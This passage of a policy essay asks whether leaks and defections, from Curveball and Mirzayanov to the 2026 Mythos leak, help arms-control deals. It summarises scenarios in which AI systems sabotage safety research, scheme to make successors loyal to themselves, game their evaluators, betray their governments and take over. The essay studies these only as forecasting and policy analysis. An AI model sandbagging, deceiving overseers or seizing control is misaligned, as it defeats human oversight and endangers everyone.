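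There may also have been a domestic motive. A CIA reply to Perroots suggested that Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB before he became leader, could have played up the threat to win the army's support. Gordievsky suspected an internal political ploy.

In 2025, the State Department removed 15 pages on the episode, including Perroots's memo, from its official history after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo. The National Security Archive republished the pages that November.

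### Did the reports change Reagan's mind?

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, were discussing a private channel to Moscow at the time. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. Some people connect these events to Gordievsky's reports.

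The British committee's paper came in March 1984, too late to have influenced the diary entry or the speech. Earlier reports could have influenced them, and Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered discussing Gordievsky's information with him several times in 1983 and 1984. But McFarlane said in 1988 that the information had not changed the policy. By his account, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. McFarlane also said Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him, and meant to ignore it in either case.

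The Archive says the diary contradicts McFarlane. On his last point it does, because a president who wants to reassure Moscow is not ignoring its fear. But the diary doesn't show where Reagan got the idea. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise says that what prompted the entry "remains unclear", and that the department's historians found almost nothing to show that news of the Soviet alert had reached him by then. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had also depressed him that October. He later asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders were really afraid or just making propaganda, so he evidently still hadn't made up his mind.

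Gordievsky gave his fullest account only after he fell under suspicion and the British smuggled him out of the Soviet Union in 1985. American officials received it that October, a month before Reagan's first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the arrival of a Soviet leader who wanted to negotiate explains the summit much better than Gordievsky's account does.

Gordievsky gave London a new inside view of the KGB. Washington had already heard about Soviet fear through many channels and largely discounted it. The documents show clearly that British intelligence on Soviet fears moved Thatcher to act, but not that Gordievsky's reports changed Reagan's policy. The clearest result was private British pressure on the United States. No agreement can be traced to that pressure, though some in Washington also supported warning Moscow about nuclear exercises. One British official wrote that the committee's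 assessment, however reliable it was, had been a "catalyst" for considering such measures. NATO would lose little by telling Moscow about exercises in advance, even if the scare turned out to be false.

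## Revelations that were false, ignored or used against an agreement

NATO risked little by believing Oleg Gordievsky, but in 2003 the United States went to war partly because it believed an Iraqi informant who had made up his story. Only one American official had met him. True revelations can also fail to produce an agreement. A government may ignore one to save a treaty it is about to sign, or publish one to wreck an agreement it dislikes. A leak may also embarrass the government that was pressing for an agreement.

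### Hussein Kamel and the weapons that no longer existed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. A new inspection body, UNSCOM, was to check that Iraq complied. According to the official British Iraq Inquiry (2016), UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995 with evidence of a secret biological weapons programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing germs in bulk, but did not admit putting them into weapons.

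On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had deliberately misled the inspectors, and on 20 August it handed over a large store of documents. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, didn't interview Kamel until 22 August, so Iraq's leaders were apparently reacting to what they expected him to say. Soviet officials had also expected awkward questions after Vladimir Pasechnik defected, but they tightened their cover-up. Iraq was in a much weaker position than the Soviet Union, because sanctions were ruining its economy and inspectors were already in the country.

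UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records the three-hour interview in Amman. Kamel said that no biological weapons remained and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones, but that Iraq had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers so that it could restart production. He first said that the biological weapons were destroyed after the inspectors arrived, then said it was before, and he denied a crash nuclear project that Iraq had just admitted. He also called Khidir Hamza, a former nuclear official who had left Iraq, "a professional liar". Hamza testified to the US Senate in 2002 about the danger of an Iraqi bomb.

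Kamel was right on the main point. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, on an order Saddam had given Kamel.

But his defection made Western analysts more suspicious, because it exposed a campaign of deception directed from the top. On 24 August 1995, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought it unlikely that Iraq was hiding a significant stock of chemical weapons. By June 1996 the committee doubted that Iraq had accounted for everything, and it no longer believed that the biological programme was gone. The Iraq Inquiry cites an earlier review that found no reliable new intelligence behind the change in the biological assessment. Officials attributed the change to the defection, gaps in Iraq's figures and its lack of cooperation. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden the destruction of weapons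 from inspectors, and in May 1996 it admitted burning some of the documents it had concealed.

American leaders later used Kamel's defection to argue for war. Vice-President Dick Cheney, quoted in Scoop's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* (2003), said that defections had often taught the West more than inspections had. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said the defection had forced Iraq to admit making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents, a stockpile he said nobody had accounted for. The media watchdog FAIR pointed out that officials often cited such quantities without adding that Kamel said Iraq had destroyed them.

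They could fairly have argued that Kamel's statement was seven years old and that inspectors had been absent since 1998, which gave Iraq time to rebuild. But the production figures they were quoting were even older. Someone with access to the interview notes was angry enough to leak them to *Newsweek*, according to The Intercept's *Trump Is Right, Bush Lied* (2016). The magazine ran a brief story on 3 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, but it had no effect. Kamel could not speak up himself because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and died within days in a gun battle with members of his own clan.

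### Curveball's factories on wheels

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who said he was a chemical engineer, reached Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed on his claims, which became almost 100 reports under the code name Curveball, but would not let American officers question him. Before he appeared, American agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, largely because of his claims, they said with high confidence that Iraq had them.

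On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell (2003), the US secretary of state, presented the story to the Security Council. He described an eyewitness who had supervised one of the mobile factories and had seen an accident in 1998 that killed 12 technicians. He said Iraq had at least seven such factories, on perhaps 18 trucks. He also cited three other sources. American intelligence had labelled one of them a fabricator nine months earlier, but nobody had told Powell. Another withdrew his account after the invasion.

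People still disagree about who knew of the doubts. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) sets out the competing accounts. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European chief, said a German official had privately warned him about the source. He said he had passed the warning on more than once, the last time by phone to the agency's director, George Tenet, the night before Powell's speech. Tenet remembered only a call about a phone number. He and his deputy denied hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

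The analysts who believed Curveball were impressed by the technical detail, and American contractors confirmed that his design would work. But this proved only that somebody could build a germ factory on a truck. Satellite pictures of the site he described showed a wall across the route the trucks were supposed to take. After Kamel, analysts were used to explaining such contradictions as Iraqi deception, and they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

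Unlike many leakers, Curveball risked little by talking, and his information helped him settle in Germany. Some CIA officers noticed that he became less helpful once he had permission to stay.

His story also made inspections look pointless. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and Powell asked how they could find 18 trucks among the many thousands on Iraq's roads. Take a hypothetical analyst who is 90% sure that Iraq has secret germ factories. If the factories are in buildings and inspectors have an 80% chance of finding them, a search that finds nothing should cut his confidence to about 64%. If they are on trucks and the chance is only 5%, the same result should barely change it.

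The inspectors still looked, and on 7 March their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). He thought the main remaining disarmament questions would take months to resolve, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

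Investigators found no mobile weapons factories afterwards, and the CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam's government, RFE/RL reported. The war would probably have happened without him, since the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting it and made separate claims about chemical and nuclear weapons. But he supplied some of the most vivid evidence in Powell's speech and made it harder to argue for giving the inspectors more time.

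### Vil Mirzayanov and a treaty that was almost ready

Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed a real weapons programme, and governments mostly avoided discussing it for a quarter of a century. He had spent many years at the Moscow institute that developed a new family of nerve agents, now usually called Novichoks. He first wrote about the work in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but few people noticed. On 16 September 1992, he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account in *Moscow News*. The Russian security service arrested him that October for revealing state secrets, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994.

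Negotiators in Geneva had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) about two weeks before the second article appeared, and they did not reopen the text. The treaty bans chemical weapons and, unlike the biological treaty, provides for inspections. Governments, including Russia's, began signing it in January 1993, and the new agents stayed off its lists of chemicals.

The CWC still banned the agents, because it covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. But the lists determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check, so leaving the agents out made it easier for Russia to say nothing about them.

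The negotiators had several reasons to leave the text alone. They had worked on it for more than a decade, and changing the lists would have invited other governments to reopen compromises of their own. Listing the agents would also have meant publishing what they were, which might have helped others make them. Washington and London had just obtained Russia's promises on germ weapons in the Trilateral Statement, published two days before the *Moscow News* article, and they may not have wanted another quarrel with Boris Yeltsin so soon. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can make cheating look common, which would have been another reason for silence. It is unclear which reason mattered most.

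The secrecy lasted long after the treaty was safe. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, the State Department told American diplomats not to discuss Mirzayanov's memoir and to quietly discourage others from doing so. According to Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, the United States and its allies became open about the agents only after someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with one in Britain in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, and Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats.

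The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that the attack led the CWC's members to add the agents to the lists in November 2019. Russia made its own proposal for the lists while denying it had ever had a Novichok programme. In a 2018 memo reported by TASS, Russia said that Mirzayanov had no real knowledge of developing toxic chemicals and had based his formula on data from an American institute. Those claims are hard to reconcile with his arrest in 1992 for revealing state secrets.

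UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC's Annex on Chemicals* (2022) asks whether the new listing solved the problem of compliance or only hid it for a while. In August 2020, about two months after the listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent, which suggests that the problem remained.

Even so, the negotiators' choice in 1992 is defensible. Russia might not have signed the CWC if other governments had insisted on discussing the new agents, and under the treaty it destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons by 2017. The silence of later years is harder to defend, because by the 2000s the treaty was in force and almost every country had joined, so raising the subject would no longer have endangered it.

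### Iran's archive and the end of the 2015 deal

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of papers and disks on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them on television on 30 April. Eight days later, President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal.

Netanyahu had already told Trump about the archive roughly two months earlier, according to Axios' *Netanyahu briefed Trump on Iran's "nuclear archive" two months ago* (2018). He chose to present it publicly at the end of April because Trump had to decide about the deal by 12 May. An Israeli official said that Israel also wanted to wait until the French president and the German chancellor had finished their visits to Washington, where both had asked Trump to stay in the deal.

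Most of what Netanyahu showed was also familiar to specialists. The IAEA had concluded in December 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought the presentation was largely consistent with the agency's earlier reports. In the Israeli government's *PM Netanyahu presents conclusive proof of Iranian secret nuclear weapons program*, Netanyahu said that Iran had shelved the project under pressure in 2003 but kept its know-how.

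The archive did add original documents. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli think tank, argued that earlier reports had relied on intelligence that few countries could see, so Iran's friends could always question it. Iranian papers with official stamps were much harder to dismiss. They also contained technical detail and pointed to places the IAEA had never visited. Inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites, some of which they had learned about from the archive. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction. This was partly why the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing.

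The archive was useful for inspections, and the American government could have used it that way in 2018. Brookings' *Israeli intelligence coup could help Trump fix the Iran deal* (2018) suggested using the archive to fix the faults Trump saw in the agreement, though it said Netanyahu meant to end the deal.

The Jerusalem Center concluded from the documents that the parties had negotiated the deal under false pretences, because Iran had denied ever seeking a bomb. Ernest Moniz, who had helped to negotiate it as US energy secretary, replied that everyone knew about the old programme and that it was the reason for such strict verification, according to The Iran Primer (2018). Moniz's argument is stronger. The American negotiators had not believed Iran's denials, so the documents did not show that anyone had tricked them. It is more troubling that Iran had kept the files, since this suggests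 that it wanted to be able to restart the programme, but that is also a reason to want inspectors in the country. The European Union said that the archive did not put Iran's compliance with the deal in question, according to Iran Watch's *Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu Unveils Iran's Atomic Archive*.

The documents gave Trump a better justification for leaving the deal, and he cited them when he announced the withdrawal, but they probably did not change his mind. He had refused to certify the deal in October 2017 and had threatened in January to leave it. In the spring he replaced his secretary of state and his national security adviser with two critics of the agreement. On the day of Netanyahu's presentation, he said it showed that he had been "100 percent right", according to The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu*.

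### Snowden and the agreement on commercial hacking

In early 2013 the United States was building a public case against China for stealing business secrets. In February the American security company Mandiant traced years of hacking of companies to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In March the White House publicly called on China to stop, and in April the two governments agreed to set up a working group on cyber issues. President Obama planned to press China's leader, Xi Jinping, about the thefts when they met in California on 7 and 8 June.

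On 5 June a newspaper published the first story based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who objected mainly to its mass surveillance. On 7 June the *Guardian* published a secret directive in which Obama had told officials to draw up a list of foreign targets for possible cyber attacks. Within a week Snowden told a newspaper in Hong Kong, where he was staying, that the NSA had been hacking computers there and in mainland China.

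Obama still raised the thefts with Xi, but Chinese officials and newspapers could now answer that the United States was the worse offender. American officials regarded spying for national security as normal, but not stealing trade secrets to help companies. The leaks gave China less reason to accept this distinction, which it had not accepted before.

The leaks probably cost Washington some months of diplomatic pressure, but they are harder to blame for the whole delay until September 2015. The working group first met in July 2013, a month after the leaks began. China suspended it in May 2014 because the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Beijing had also been denying all such thefts before Snowden's leaks, so no agreement was close when they began.

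The threat of sanctions seems to have finally moved Beijing to negotiate. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of people and companies that profited from cyber theft. That summer the government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate, and on 25 September the two presidents announced a deal.

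Each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The Americans had pressed all along for this distinction between commercial theft and ordinary espionage. The promise did not restrict ordinary espionage, which suited both governments. The United States could hardly have offered to give up such spying after Snowden's disclosures.

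China's compliance was mixed. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the army may have contributed to the fall. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

### What the five cases share

In all five cases, the government with the most power over the outcome already had a policy and fitted the new information to it. The Bush administration used the parts of Curveball's and Kamel's accounts that supported a war. The CWC's negotiators wanted signatures, Trump wanted to leave the Iran deal, and Beijing wanted an answer to the charge of theft. In Fearon's terms, the revelations did little to change how much any of them valued a bargain.

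Accuracy made surprisingly little difference to how these revelations were received. Curveball's false story was included in a speech to the Security Council, while Kamel's true statement that the weapons were gone received only a brief article in *Newsweek*. Mirzayanov was also right, but that didn't help him for 26 years.

Governments sometimes changed course, but usually after something had made it harder to carry on as before. Iraq opened its files in 1995 while under sanctions and facing inspectors. China made its promise when sanctions were close, and the CWC's members listed the nerve agents after an attack in an English city. Kamel's defection is a partial exception to the pattern of failure because it forced a disclosure, though this did not lead to a settlement with Iraq.

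Bad timing seems to be another thing these cases have in common. Mirzayanov's fuller article came out about two weeks after the negotiators had finished their text, and *Newsweek* published Kamel's statement about two weeks before the war. Earlier publication might have helped Kamel's account, but it is less clear that it would have helped Mirzayanov, because his first article came out almost a year before the negotiators finished, when they could still have changed the lists.

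## Leaks in AI scenarios and wargames

The leak in *AI 2027* has advantages that Hussein Kamel's and Vil Mirzayanov's disclosures lacked. The leaked memo is accurate, a major newspaper reports it about a month after the safety team writes it, and governments around the world respond. Even so, Washington and Beijing do not sign a treaty until 2028 at the earliest, and the leak contributes little to it. In the same group's next scenario, the two governments make a deal without a leak.

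### What the memo contains

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. During training, OpenBrain mostly rewarded the system for succeeding at difficult tasks and could check its honesty in only a few areas, so Agent-4 developed its own goals. It plans to make the next system, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain.

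The safety team has only indirect evidence of this. An older model that tests Agent-4 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The probes give false alarms, and each oddity could have an innocent explanation, but the memo argues that together they are a reason for concern. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to the older model. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

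Earlier in the year, OpenBrain had sidelined or fired some employees who sympathised with AI safety, fearing they would become whistleblowers. Somebody leaks the memo anyway, and in October the *New York Times* runs the story under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Besides explaining why Agent-4's makers distrust it, the story reports test results showing that it is extremely capable at biological weapons work and persuasion, and could automate most white-collar jobs. A rival could learn from those results how far behind it is, but not how to catch up.

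The public reaction is huge, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the safety team. America's allies discover that Washington has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

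Some of this anger is about things other than misalignment. The allies are furious partly because Washington misled them, and many members of Congress care more about jobs. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have tried for years to turn Americans against AI, help spread the backlash. The leak is at least partly a chance for Beijing to embarrass a rival, as Edward Snowden's was in 2013.

### A treaty that China already wanted

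China is already interested in an arms control treaty before the leak, because it expects to fall further behind the United States. In August 2027 it has about 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while American companies have 70%. Its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

Beijing also knows a good deal about OpenBrain already. China had learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American investigators caught its last spy at the company. It would already know that a powerful secret system existed, though the evidence of misalignment would be new. The American public first hears about Agent-4 from the newspaper, so the leak probably changes opinion in America and among its allies more than in Beijing.

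American diplomats had already considered the situation that the memo describes. In August they asked whether the two countries could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue, and how they might monitor a halt. But the government preferred to extend its lead. Two months later it has some evidence of that kind and still doesn't propose a halt.

The government does set up a joint committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The White House was already nervous about the speed of progress and the company's growing power, so the leak is not the only cause. Researchers and executives who want to keep using Agent-4 tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. According to the text, both options "seem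 extreme and unlikely".

### How the two endings reach a deal

The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November China's leader is desperate for a pause and offers major concessions. He fears the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. The leaked memo may have helped them make their case, but the story doesn't mention it. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and he sides with them.

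The leading country in the earlier worked example turned down an agreement for the same reason. After the leak, American voters are frightened enough to want talks, but the president isn't.

The two countries finally reach a deal in 2029, after both have built up swarms of drones, new missiles and new defences against them. Their AI systems propose that each country replace its AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, programmed to help both nations flourish. The United States switches its chips to the new system under international monitoring. But the two AIs are misaligned, and the deal is a bargain between them. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Judged by its signed agreement and monitored compliance, this is the most successful negotiation in the story, but the inspectors can check only which system is running on the chips and have no way to verify its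 goals.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to rein in Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds successors that its staff can understand better. The leak plausibly matters in this ending, because it helped create the committee that stops the company. But it doesn't produce the treaty, which comes in mid-2028, when the United States and China both have superhuman AI and fear a war. Their AIs do much of the bargaining, and China's AI, which is misaligned, betrays Beijing in return for resources in space.

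The same leak precedes both endings, so it evidently isn't meant to be decisive. The endings diverge because of a vote inside one American committee.

### A deal without a leak

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, Plan A, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release and noted that Vice-President JD Vance had read the earlier scenario. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It begins in a world much like that of the first scenario, but the United States makes good decisions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

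*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts a scenario in which Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but it changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the president declares that the "mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes cooperation to China, which accepts. Chinese leaders have been worrying about job losses, social unrest, rogue AI and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

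Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that several "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model that alarmed officials in 2026, convince Washington that it is losing control. He also thinks a deal would suit China, which is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither he nor Hamamoto mentions a leak in describing how the deal comes about. A "Mythos moment" could conceivably include a leak, but the phrase seems to mean a shock from what a new model can do.

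Disclosure matters more once Plan A's deal exists. In the first year, owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales, inspectors visit the other side's facilities, and all new training stops. According to Hamamoto, analysts cannot trace about 1% of computing power to a final location. Satellite images later reveal half of that. To find the rest, the two governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. This offer pays people to act as informants, which helps with compliance, the last of the four outcomes, but not with starting talks.

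From 2030 the deal also requires companies to make almost all their AI research visible, so that rivals and outside auditors can warn about a badly trained model. An employee with a worrying memo would have less need to leak it, because competitors could already inspect the training methods it described. Until such a deal exists, employees would need protection. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, says he wants governments to adopt whistleblower protections now, among other measures.

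Kokotajlo also doubts that the deal would look like a traditional treaty, where diplomats sign a document and go home. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff constantly discussed who would do what, even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. If he is right, it may be hard to tell when talks have become an agreement.

### The authors' odds

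The authors do not expect Plan A to happen. They compared it with several other courses the United States might take, and Hamamoto reports the range of their estimates. The last column gives author Eli Lifland's median estimate of the chance that each plan would prevent misaligned AI from taking over if the United States tried it from early 2029.

| Plan | Approach | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
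|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown agreed with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotage China's programme and use the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The table omits Plan S, an indefinite halt, which the authors include under "other" outcomes. Rodriguez and Cox give higher odds, 5–20%, but their estimate is for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes.

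Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the authors also estimate about a 48% chance that a signed deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3–15% chance of reaching a deal, this puts the chance of a deal that is signed and stays sound for a decade at roughly 2% to 8%.

In the scenario's sketch of Plan C, the president cannot agree with Beijing on verification after a year of talks with companies, China and other governments. China insists on checking American compliance itself, but the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. A group of middle powers, including Britain, France and Japan, pushes hard for a deal and doesn't get one. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts this kind of failure. A leaked memo about misalignment would not help solve it, because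 both governments could believe the memo and still worry about what foreign inspectors would see.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. That order would make leaking more useful, because a leak's strongest effect in the first scenario is on American politics. A frightened Congress can regulate American companies without waiting for China to agree to a treaty.

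### Where the political will would come from

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. He accepts that both countries could fear uncontrolled AI, but says a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sees the research or who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those terms could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

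Friedman also criticises what he calls an "awakening" theory of politics. In their answers to common questions, the authors suggest that Chinese leaders don't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence and will change their position when they do. Friedman replies that the leaders might understand the risks perfectly well and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one that foreigners can inspect. If so, a leak would have little effect on them, because they already understand the risks.

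This argument is strong, but it probably goes too far if he means better information could never help. A leak that frightened both governments could still lead them to accept terms they would otherwise refuse, as in the worked example.

American politics is also more complicated than the scenario suggests. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls legislation and spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The authors expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, but hardlyworking1's generally admiring *Executive summary* points out that they don't discuss it further because they assume that America acts well. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement suggested that politicians facing angry voters might instead take over the companies, which would be easier to explain in an election campaign than a treaty with China. Something milder happens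 in the earlier scenario, where the government first responds to the leak by tightening its control over OpenBrain instead of calling Beijing.

The authors reply that they never claimed the political will was likely. The announcement calls the plan only "plausible enough to aim for". Alexander writes that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. He also argues that political change comes in crises, when people who already have a workable plan can shape the response.

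This is a fair defence of writing the plan down, since it would be odd to reject every policy that needs a competent government. But it leaves open what would make a real president act, which might be a leak. Plan A shows what two willing governments could do, so it is better evidence about what an agreement would contain than about how one would begin. Friedman suggests starting much smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities and limited visits to declared civilian sites. A government alarmed by a leak could probably manage one of those sooner than a worldwide inspection system.

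### What stories and games can show

Writing a detailed scenario can expose gaps in an argument, a method the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny". The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail, or look much messier, when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. The same method can test the claim that a leak could lead to talks. In *AI 2027*, every step from the memo to the summits makes sense, but the chain might break at the president's decision.

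A coherent story can still be very unlikely, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose a leak produces a treaty only if the press reports it prominently, the rival believes it, the leading government becomes alarmed, the two sides agree on how to share the benefits, and they find a way to verify the deal. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened (an invented figure), the chance of all five happening is about 17%.

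The authors compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and say that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. The leak, the summits and the treaties all come after that.

Their first scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Players in such exercises can make moves the author would not have thought of. The best-known public series on AI is probably Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while the technology advances. In 2024 its facilitators described what they had learned from 43 games over four years. International agreements and doubts about whether they would hold came up repeatedly, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The facilitators thought cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

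They reported recurring patterns rather than a success rate, so the games don't show how often rivals would cooperate in practice. Even a precise rate would not mean much, because the designers decide which moves are possible and how dangerous the technology is, and the players don't answer to voters, generals or shareholders. People who spend a day playing a game about AI risk are probably also more worried about it than the average minister.

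The games offer little direct evidence about leaks. Cybersecurity is the closest of the facilitators' main themes, but it mostly concerns theft. A government that steals a rival's model gains know-how and has reason to keep quiet, while a whistleblower who leaks a memo warns everyone. Theft and leaks could have opposite effects on a rival. A wargame could test the effect of a leak by giving some groups of players a leaked memo halfway through and others nothing, then comparing how many groups start talks. This would still measure the behaviour of players rather than real governments, but it would be better evidence than a single story.

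Other forecasters start from different assumptions. "The Plateau" is a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. In it, a shortage of training data limits progress, AI agents learn to game the systems that check their work, and by 2027 development shifts towards smaller, cheaper models. A safety memo could also leak in that world, but it would probably describe an embarrassing product fault, and no government would call a summit about it.

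Published scenarios may also change how people react to a real leak. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people have read the 2025 scenario. An official who has read it might recognise a genuine memo more quickly and know what to ask, but might equally suspect that someone had copied it from the scenario.

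## The 2026 Mythos leak and the talks between Washington and Beijing

On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* reported that the American AI company Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, which the company thought posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Seven weeks later President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing. By the end of September their governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Mythos leak is the closest real counterpart so far to the leak in *AI 2027*, but it was an accident, and Anthropic was already preparing to publish the main news.

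### What the files revealed

The leak began with a setting in Anthropic's publishing software that made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Many of the files were discarded images and banners. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the file store after *Fortune* told it about the problem.

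In the draft announcement, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). It also warned that similar models would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic therefore planned to offer early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers and called it "a step change".

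Anthropic said the files did not involve its AI systems or security architecture. If that is true, a rival could learn from the files that the model existed and roughly how good it was, but not how to build it.

The draft was also weaker evidence than most leaks because nobody took a risk to reveal it and it was a product announcement, with headings and a publication date. Companies have an obvious reason to call their products the most powerful ever made. The warning about hackers was probably sincere, but an official in Beijing could have discounted it as marketing.

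### Twelve days before the announcement

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, twelve days after the leak. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the day after *Fortune*'s report, presumably because investors thought the model might do some of those companies' work or defeat their products. Governments do not seem to have changed any policy in those twelve days.

Officials became alarmed after the announcement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a *Los Angeles Times* article from the week of the Beijing summit, describes a model that people in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. It could break into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare systems. Anthropic itself warned the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss their vulnerabilities,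 and was worried enough afterwards to recommend that the government review future models before release.

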